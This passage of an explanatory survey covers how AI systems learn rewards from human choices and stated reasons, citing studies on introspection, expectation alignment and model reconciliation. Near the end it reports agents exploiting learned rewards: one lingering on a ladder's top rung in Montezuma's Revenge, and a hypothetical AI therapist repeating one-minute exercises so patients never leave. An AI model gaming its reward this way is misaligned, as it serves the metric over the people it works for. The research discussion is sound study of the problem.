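The program scales each criterion to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them up with adjustable weights. From each state in the original trajectory, it builds an alternative one action at a time, using random continuations to estimate which next action leads to the best total. It then keeps the highest-scoring pair of original and alternative. A faster algorithm deviates for three actions and then lets the trained agent choose the rest. The thorough search averaged 1.44 on the combined score and took 15 seconds per pair, the faster one averaged 1.32 and took 5 seconds, and random alternatives averaged 1.10.

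The test used a grid world in which an agent rescues seven people from a burning building and fights the fire. The researchers inferred a reward from 1,000 demonstrations, generated 800 pairs, and trained a neural network on them in place of a human reader. The network learned to predict the rewards of the trajectories in each pair, and the difference between them, from 46 numerical features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object. On new pairs, the correlation between its predictions and the inferred reward was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. The network learned most from pairs produced by the thorough search and far less from random pairs. Of the six criteria, validity mattered most.

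This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward, but it is much weaker evidence that a person could extract it. Few people would study 800 explanations, and nobody can track 46 features at once. The researchers note that short trajectories made little difference to the network but could matter a great deal to someone with limited attention. The network's task was also easier, because it only had to imitate the learned reward, whereas a person has to notice where that reward departs from their own goal. The researchers say that their experiments do not prove the pairs are informative for humans, and they call for a user study.

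Another limit in the example of the car and the dogs is that both trajectories in a pair start from the same state and differ only in the agent's actions. Braking or swerving cannot remove the pedestrian from the scene, so a recording of a person with dogs cannot produce a pair that contrasts that scene with one containing a lone dog.

### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

Another kind of help doesn't ask the person to interpret the reward at all. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward ranks trajectories in the same order as a person. It is

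(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change it, and neither does adding a shaping term that cancels along a trajectory, if the compared trajectories start the same way.

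In their example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A sensible person would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs, and the person and the reward agree on five of them. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

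That one disagreement makes an agent accept a 10% chance of a crash, but the coefficient weights it the same as a disagreement on any other pair. Different rewards can also all get a perfect score. All four rewards in the dog example rank the recorded trips correctly, so all four would score 1 on them. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour, and found in their test domain that 12 such trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200.

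Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that must find food and water in a small grid. Everyone saw video clips of 12 trajectories and an expert's ranking of them. Each person made four choices with the reward functions alone, four with the coefficient added, and four with the coefficient and a plot of where the rankings differed.

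| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained the better agent | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The differences in success and workload were significant, but those in time were not. With the reward functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, even though all of them had done research on reinforcement learning and the rewards had only a few terms. This is discouraging for any method that expects ordinary users to read a reward function.

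The improvement is weaker evidence of understanding because participants with the coefficient could simply pick the larger number. The "expert" ranking also came from the same measure of success that the researchers later used to decide which reward was better, so it was free of human error.

A follow-up removed some of these advantages. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of clips by eye, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. The control group of five could see each trajectory's total reward, so they could check every pair themselves. The other six also saw the coefficient, updated after each change. Agents trained on the final rewards from these six touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts,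 compared with 20% for the control group. The one-sided test was significant, but the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The second group could have worked out the coefficient from the totals, so a summary alone may have helped people use information they already had. The coefficient also gives people a way to check whether their feedback has improved a system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that users may assume by default that it has. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

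### Do people know why they chose?

The coefficient needs only a person's choices, while learning from rationales also needs the reasons behind them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to these reasons. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

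Another study they discuss resembles the feature queries of Basu and colleagues. Participants read a job applicant's file and rated the applicant on several qualities, while the researchers varied facts such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Their reports were accurate for ratings of intelligence but otherwise had little relation to the measured effects. Other people who only guessed how such facts would affect someone's opinion gave very similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements with general theories about what makes a plausible reason. These explanations are accurate when the theory is right, as it is for academic records and intelligence.

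Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter when counting those they reported afterwards. When they didn't notice, they defended a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

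Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that the researchers in these experiments measured an influence by comparing groups, while each participant saw only one condition and could not have observed the difference. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggest that people in the stocking experiment may have inspected the stockings from left to right and favoured the one they had just inspected when none was better. If so, position affected their choice only indirectly, and they were right to deny that it was their reason.

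Other replies accept the failures but attribute them to how and when people are asked. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report accurately on what they are attending to while they work, but much less accurately when asked later to explain why. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. Participants detected 80% of the swaps in those cases. Such interviews would be far too slow for thousands of comparisons, but asking for the reason at the moment of choice, with both options still in view, takes little extra time.

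The stockings and faces gave people little to point to. A language model's answer often contains something definite, such as a wrong date, and an annotator who rejects the answer for that is probably giving the real reason. But tone can also influence annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) prompted language models to write more or less assertively and found that crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive answers. An annotator could therefore sincerely write "it is more accurate" about an answer they chose for its tone. One way to check is to change the tone, keep the facts the same, and ask the annotator again, much as RewardExplainer tests a reward model.

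### What a wrong reason teaches the system

Suppose an annotator always chooses between answers by their tone but always gives accuracy as the reason. The method of Peng and colleagues treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant, so it copies each pair with the tones swapped and keeps the verdict. The reward's weights on accuracy and a confident tone then depend on which answer was actually more accurate.

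| The preferred answer is | Original pair requires | Copied pair requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate and more confident | a + t > 0 | a − t > 0 | accuracy counts for more than tone |
| equally accurate and more confident | t > 0 | −t > 0 | the pairs conflict, and training sets t to 0 |
| less accurate and more confident | −a + t > 0 | −a − t > 0 | accuracy counts against an answer |

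In the first two rows the wrong reason does no harm, and it even removes the influence of tone, which the annotator never meant to reward. In the third row it does serious harm, because only rewards that penalise accuracy fit once the system adds the copy. The comparison alone would have allowed a reward with a = 1 and t = 2, which overvalues confidence but still values accuracy.

Over many pairs these effects combine. The best-fitting weight on tone is zero, as it was for the mushrooms' smell. If the answers in every pair differ by one unit of accuracy, and the preferred answer is the more accurate one in a share q of them, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best at

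a = ln(q / (1 − q))

The weight on accuracy is 1.39 when q = 0.8, 0 when q = 0.5, and −0.41 when q = 0.4. The false reasons therefore improve the reward when confident answers are usually the accurate ones, but make it penalize accuracy when they usually aren't.

If a program can measure the feature a person names, it can catch the case in the third row by flagging any reason that favours the rejected option. The price of a flight is easy to measure this way, but the accuracy of an essay is hard. The check would not help with choice blindness, because someone who defends a swapped choice gives a reason that suits the swapped option. The verdict and the reason then agree, even though both are wrong.

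People can be wrong about what caused their choice but right about what they want. The annotator who was swayed by tone does want accuracy, and learning from the stated reason serves that goal better than learning from the choices. But suppose a patient prefers a counselling model's reply for its warmth, and wants warmth, but writes "it is more informative" because that sounds like a better reason. The same calculation then removes warmth, which the patient values. The choices and stated reasons don't show which case applies. Asking "should the system care about tone?" might, because it asks what the person wants instead of what caused their choice.

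Methods that treat reasons as uncertain evidence avoid the abrupt reversal in the third row, but they don't correct for consistent errors in the reasons people give. Basu and colleagues allow for people occasionally naming the wrong feature, and these errors tend to average out over many queries. Nisbett and Wilson describe errors that don't average out, because people who share a theory of what counts as a good reason make the same mistake each time. More answers would then only make the system more confident in the wrong reward.

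## What if the person is mistaken about the system, the task or their own goal?

The methods so far assume that people hold a correct reward which the right questions would reveal, even though people can misreport why they made a choice. But people usually want an outcome rather than a particular reward, and they choose or approve a reward by predicting what the system will do with it. A false belief about the system can therefore lead them to ask for the wrong reward and reject the right one, even when they know exactly which outcome they want.

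### The confused buttons

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, illustrate this with an agent that can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing after that. Its supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which button leads to it. We can call the buttons left and right, with rewards r_L and r_R for pressing them.

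| | What the supervisor believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| The left button leads to | the safe state | the unsafe state |
| The right button leads to | the unsafe state | the safe state |
| A good reward needs | r_L > r_R | r_R > r_L |

No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, so any reward that the supervisor accepts sends the agent to the unsafe state. Explaining the reward makes things worse. If the agent has the correct reward and reports that it favours the right button, the supervisor will reject the explanation, and a method like REVEALE will then replace the correct reward with a wrong one.

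Mechergui and Sreedharan generalise from this case. Their first theorem is that in some situations no reward is both acceptable to the person and effective in reality. They conclude that searching for the person's one true reward cannot be a general solution. But their example depends on rewarding the button presses. A reward of 1 for reaching the safe state would satisfy the supervisor, who expects the agent to press left, and would make the agent press right.

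Rewarding outcomes doesn't help when a false belief leads the person to omit one. Suppose the owner of a self-driving car believes a separate emergency brake stops it for any animal. They write a reward that penalises only late arrival and driving on towards pedestrians. If they were right about the brake, this reward would work perfectly, so they see no reason to mention dogs. If the brake doesn't exist, the car drives on towards a lone dog.

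### Asking about states instead of rewards

To define the problem without a true reward, Mechergui and Sreedharan start from what the person expects to happen. An expectation has three parts: a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number. It limits how often the system may visit those states, with later visits counting for less. The supervisor's expectations are

- visits to the unsafe state = 0
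- visits to the safe state > 0

A reward is acceptable to the person, or "human-sufficient", if every behaviour they think the system might adopt under it meets all their expectations as they understand the task. The reward is misspecified if at least one behaviour that is optimal for it in reality breaks an expectation. The system then aims to find behaviour that meets the expectations in reality, or to recognise that none exists.

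The system isn't told the expectations, but it can work backwards from the reward. The person accepted that reward because they were content with every behaviour they foresaw. A state that appears in any of those behaviours therefore can't be forbidden, and a state that is missing from any of them can't be required. The algorithm uses this in four steps:

1. It finds the behaviours that are optimal for the stated reward in the person's picture. States that none of them visits are possibly forbidden, and states that all of them visit are possibly required.
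2. It searches for behaviour that, in reality, avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one.
3. If there is none, it asks about states that stand in the way: "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s?"
4. A yes makes the constraint permanent and a no removes it. The search then starts again, until it succeeds, proves impossible or runs out of questions.

The second step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With x(s) for how often the behaviour visits state s, it minimises the sum of the numbers d(s) ≥ 0, subject to

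x(s) − d(s) = 0 for each possibly forbidden state

x(s) + d(s) ≥ δ for each possibly required state

where δ is a small positive number. (The paper prints 0 in place of δ, but every behaviour satisfies that condition.) A positive d(s) marks a broken constraint, and so a state to ask about.

Suppose a person rewards a robot for reaching the front door quickly and expects it to go through the hall. The hall and the door might then be required, and the kitchen, which is on a longer route, might be forbidden. If the hall is locked, the robot has to ask whether it must visit the hall and whether it must avoid the kitchen. If the person answers no to both questions, the robot can go through the kitchen. If the person has just painted the kitchen floor, they can say so when the robot asks, whereas they had no reason to mention it while they thought the robot would never go there.

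Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world in which the person's beliefs about the world were slightly wrong, for example about where the obstacles were. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design, which doesn't query the person and treats every state that might be required or forbidden as if it were. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

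| Grid world | Size | Questions asked by the new method | Expectations broken by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddles | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The new method took less than four minutes on average, even on the largest grids, and by design it never chooses behaviour that breaks an expectation. The only other method that asked questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, so the results show that asking a few questions helps, but they don't show that these questions are the best ones. A program that knew the true expectations answered all the questions.

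The guarantee also requires the system to know the person's mistaken picture in full. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by giving the system a set of pictures the person might have. In the paper's example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum. They expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre on the way, so they don't think to ask for these sights. The system collects the states that are unavoidable in any of the possible pictures and asks about as few of them as it can. It starts with those it cannot reach, because no plan is safe until the person has said whether they matter. In three of four environments, on 8 × 8 grids, it needed about 3 questions, compared with about 12 for asking about every candidate. A program again gave the answers, and Tulli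 and colleagues plan to run user studies next.

A general question such as "is that all you want?" would not have helped the tourist, who would sincerely have said yes. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, make this point with a person who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The person wants it made with good leaves but doesn't say so in the request. They do explain how to make the tea: fetch the ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow these instructions. But it can work out the result the person expects from them, good tea and a ladder beside the cupboard, and ask which of these facts matter. An explanation based on a false belief can therefore still be informative if the system interprets it according to that belief.

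### Correcting the person's picture

The system can also try to correct the false belief, an approach Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017 as model reconciliation. The system explains its decision by telling the person how their understanding differs from its own, ideally including only what they need to understand the decision. The supervisor who mixed up the buttons only needs to be told, "The right button leads to the safe state."

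*Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to rewards. In its example, a program sends two repair workers to three buildings. A fault left too long carries a penalty of 250 at the first building and 125 at each of the others. All three buildings appear to have faults, and the program sends both workers to the first. The user proposes sending one worker to the second building instead.

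The program then looks for the smallest change to its own weights that would make the user's proposal at least as good as its own. If a₁ to a₅ are its weights for the three penalties and two wages, it chooses w₁ to w₅ to minimise

|w₁ − a₁| + … + |w₅ − a₅|

subject to Q(user's action) ≥ Q(program's action)

where Q is the expected future reward under the weights w. All the program's weights are 1. The answer is 0.68 for the first building's penalty and almost exactly 1 for everything else, so the program tells the user that they seem to value that penalty at about 70% of what it does. The user may have forgotten that faults there cost more.

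Kraske and colleagues present this as a proof of concept without human tests, and note that one disputed action is compatible with many sets of weights. More fundamentally, the method attributes the whole disagreement to weights. A user who wrongly believes that one worker always fixes a fault would also object to sending two, even if they agreed with the program about every penalty. The objection could even be right, because the program's approximate planner does not always find the best action.

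In the example where the supervisor confuses the buttons, the method would wrongly treat a false belief as a different goal. The supervisor proposes the left button, which actually leads to the unsafe state. The only weights that justify this choice value the unsafe state at least as highly as the safe one, so the program would report that the supervisor seems indifferent to safety.

Reconciliation is also risky when the system's reward is the one that needs correcting. Kraske and colleagues' explanation moves the user towards the program's weights. If the first building's penalty was a typing error, a persuasive explanation could lead the user to drop a valid objection. They mention that the same estimate could instead be used to update the program, but they do not test this.

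### A two-way exchange

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested an exchange in which the system learns from the person while explaining itself. In its game, three robot scouts cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares that contains bombs. Four goals compete: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. The human commander receives a percentage weight for each goal. The scouts don't know these weights and start by assuming 25% each. In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it.

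The scouts learn from these answers in two ways. They assume that the commander tends to accept routes that serve the important goals. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them, and so chooses among the eight possible combinations of answers according to

P(answers) ∝ e^(−β × distance²)

where the distance is between the weights the scouts would hold after those answers and the true weights. The scouts don't know the true weights, so they use their own first update as a stand-in.

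The researchers divided students from two Californian universities into three groups. The first saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw the proposals, the brief reason and a fuller explanation of what the scout would give up and how its weights had changed. The scouts learned in the same way in every group, so any difference in what they learned had to come from the commanders' answers. The analysis included 135 people, 45 in each group, after the researchers removed 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers.

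| Group | Rank correlation between the scouts' weights and the true ones | Did commanders get better at estimating the scouts' weights? | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | no | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | yes | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | yes | 32.3 minutes |

If no goals are tied, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs of goals are in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%. Both groups that received explanations taught the scouts significantly better than the group that didn't, and the difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. This is direct evidence from people that a system's explanations can improve the feedback it receives.

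The reason is less clear. Commanders who received full explanations understood the scouts' weights better than those who received brief ones, but their scouts learned no more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have had no attention to spare, or that accepting and rejecting routes was feedback too coarse to convey what they had understood. Perhaps the brief explanations helped mainly by telling commanders what goal a route on the map served, which would make the route easier to judge whatever they believed about the scouts. Trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups.

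The commanders could also see the correct weights throughout, so they could not be wrong about the goal. They could still be wrong about the scouts, and the explanations reduced that error.

### When a reason names a step on the way

People are often unclear about which of the things they want are goals and which are only means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

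They use an example with three states to prove that confusing the two can be disastrous. The true reward per time step is 0 in a waiting state, −1 in an intermediate state, and a large number M at the goal. From the waiting state, an attempt to move to the intermediate state succeeds with a small probability ε. The next move takes the agent to the goal, after which it returns to the waiting state. The agent can also stay in the waiting or intermediate state indefinitely.

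With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 time steps on average: 100 of waiting, one on the step and one at the goal. It earns 99, or 0.97 per time step. Staying on the step forever earns −1 per time step, the worst possible result.

The step is unpleasant but valuable, because the goal comes next. Its value, meaning the future reward it leads to compared with waiting, is about 97. Now suppose the learned reward is a mixture, 90% true reward and 10% value:

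| | True reward | Value compared with waiting | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | −1 | 97.1 | 8.8 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

The learned reward is still far higher for the goal than for the step. But a full cycle now earns an average of (8.8 + 99.9) / 102, or 1.07 per time step, while staying on the step earns 8.8. An agent trained on this reward therefore stops just short of the goal and stays there. In this example, a mixture with slightly more than 2% value is enough to cause this behavior.

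Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this happens for any fixed share of value, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a share of at least 10%, their proof requires M above 900 and ε below about 0.033, though less extreme cases can fail too, as the numbers above show. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect the same problem wherever the system can easily linger at a step on the way to the goal and can rarely revisit the goal itself. The problem arises because the system collects a state's value again at every moment it stays there. Rewarding only the change in value from one state to the next would be harmless.

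Ordinary preference learning can produce this confusion. Someone comparing two short clips will naturally prefer the one that ends closer to success, but the Bradley-Terry formula attributes the preference to rewards within the clip. In the second theorem, a person compares single moves from the same state and judges each by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. With unlimited data linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant. The third theorem shows that this reward leads to the worst behaviour in the three-state example whenever M is above a fairly small threshold (about 1.01 for ε = 0.01). With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

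Earlier researchers had seen something similar in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' choices may assign value to the short exercises themselves. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the system could keep repeating one-minute exercises.

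A person's stated reason can reinforce this mistake even when it is true. A therapist asked why one session was better might say, "because the patient held out for a minute". That reason is sincere and probably decided the choice, but a system that learns from named features would then raise the reward for holding out for a minute. Explanations from the system can reinforce the mistake too. A person who sees that the reward gives 8.8 points to the step may approve because the step is a good place to be.

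But a person's reason can also show whether they value something as a means or an end, which their choice alone can't. From "because they're healthier," the assistant can learn that Alice doesn't eat vegetables for their taste. With the therapist, the assistant has to ask a further question, such as whether a minute's resistance would still be good if the patient never progressed beyond it. Someone who treats it as a means will say no. To answer, the person has to imagine the step without what normally follows. In the three-state example, a correct answer would reveal that the step is worth −1. Marklund and colleagues do not test whether people can answer such questions reliably.

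### Behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

The supervisor who presses the wrong button could want safety and be confused, or want the unsafe state and understand the buttons perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a pair: a reward R, and a planner p that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if

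p(R) = π

For every reward R, some planner makes this true, namely one that produces π whatever the reward is. The driver who stops for a person with dogs therefore fits all of these descriptions:

| What the driver wants | How the driver acts on it |
|---|---|
| To spare people and dogs | Chooses the best action |
| To hit people and dogs | Always chooses the worst action for that goal |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits |
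| To do, in each situation, exactly what they in fact do | Chooses whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

This ambiguity is worse than the reward ambiguity in the recordings, because a test with a lone dog would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all four descriptions still fit. Without further assumptions, whatever the system does, its shortfall under some reward that fits the person is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

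When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that this doesn't help either. Turning the first driver into the second takes only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner, so their programs are about equally long. The last two descriptions are among the shortest, since they add almost nothing to a list of the driver's behaviour. A realistic account of a person would be longer because it has to include their biases in detail. The researchers argue for this last point but don't prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

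They conclude that a system needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make, which no observation can supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

### Do explanations escape the theorem?

Formally, the driver cannot settle the matter by saying, "I stopped because I care about the dog," because an explanation is just more of the behaviour that the theorem already covers. The driver who wants the car to hit dogs but always acts against their own goal would say the same thing, because it is the worst thing they could say for that goal. The driver with fixed habits would say it out of habit.

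They become evidence once the system assumes that people usually say what they want and what they believe. This assumption rules out the strange drivers and is much weaker than assuming that people act rationally. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has an even better hand. These goals are opposites, but a truthful answer to "who do you think is winning?" would show which one she has. In the same way, asking the supervisor where the left button leads would show that they are confused rather than indifferent to safety.

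Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's own assessments of their rationality. These assessments vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, and people have blind spots about their own biases. In one study they cite, people judged which choices in a decision puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A system that learns from explanations has to decide whether to count the answer before the argument or the one after it, and the person's behavior doesn't determine which is right.

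Every method that learns from people's reasons also makes assumptions about how people explain themselves, for example that whatever they leave out didn't matter. Collecting more answers doesn't correct a wrong assumption. In Marklund and colleagues' second theorem, a system with unlimited data from a consistent person still learns the wrong reward because it assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip.

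Researchers can test such assumptions by giving people a goal, as Yuan and colleagues did, and checking whether their feedback leads the system to it. This works only if participants adopt the goal they are given. It also can't show whether people explain their own goals equally well without the correct weights written down for them.
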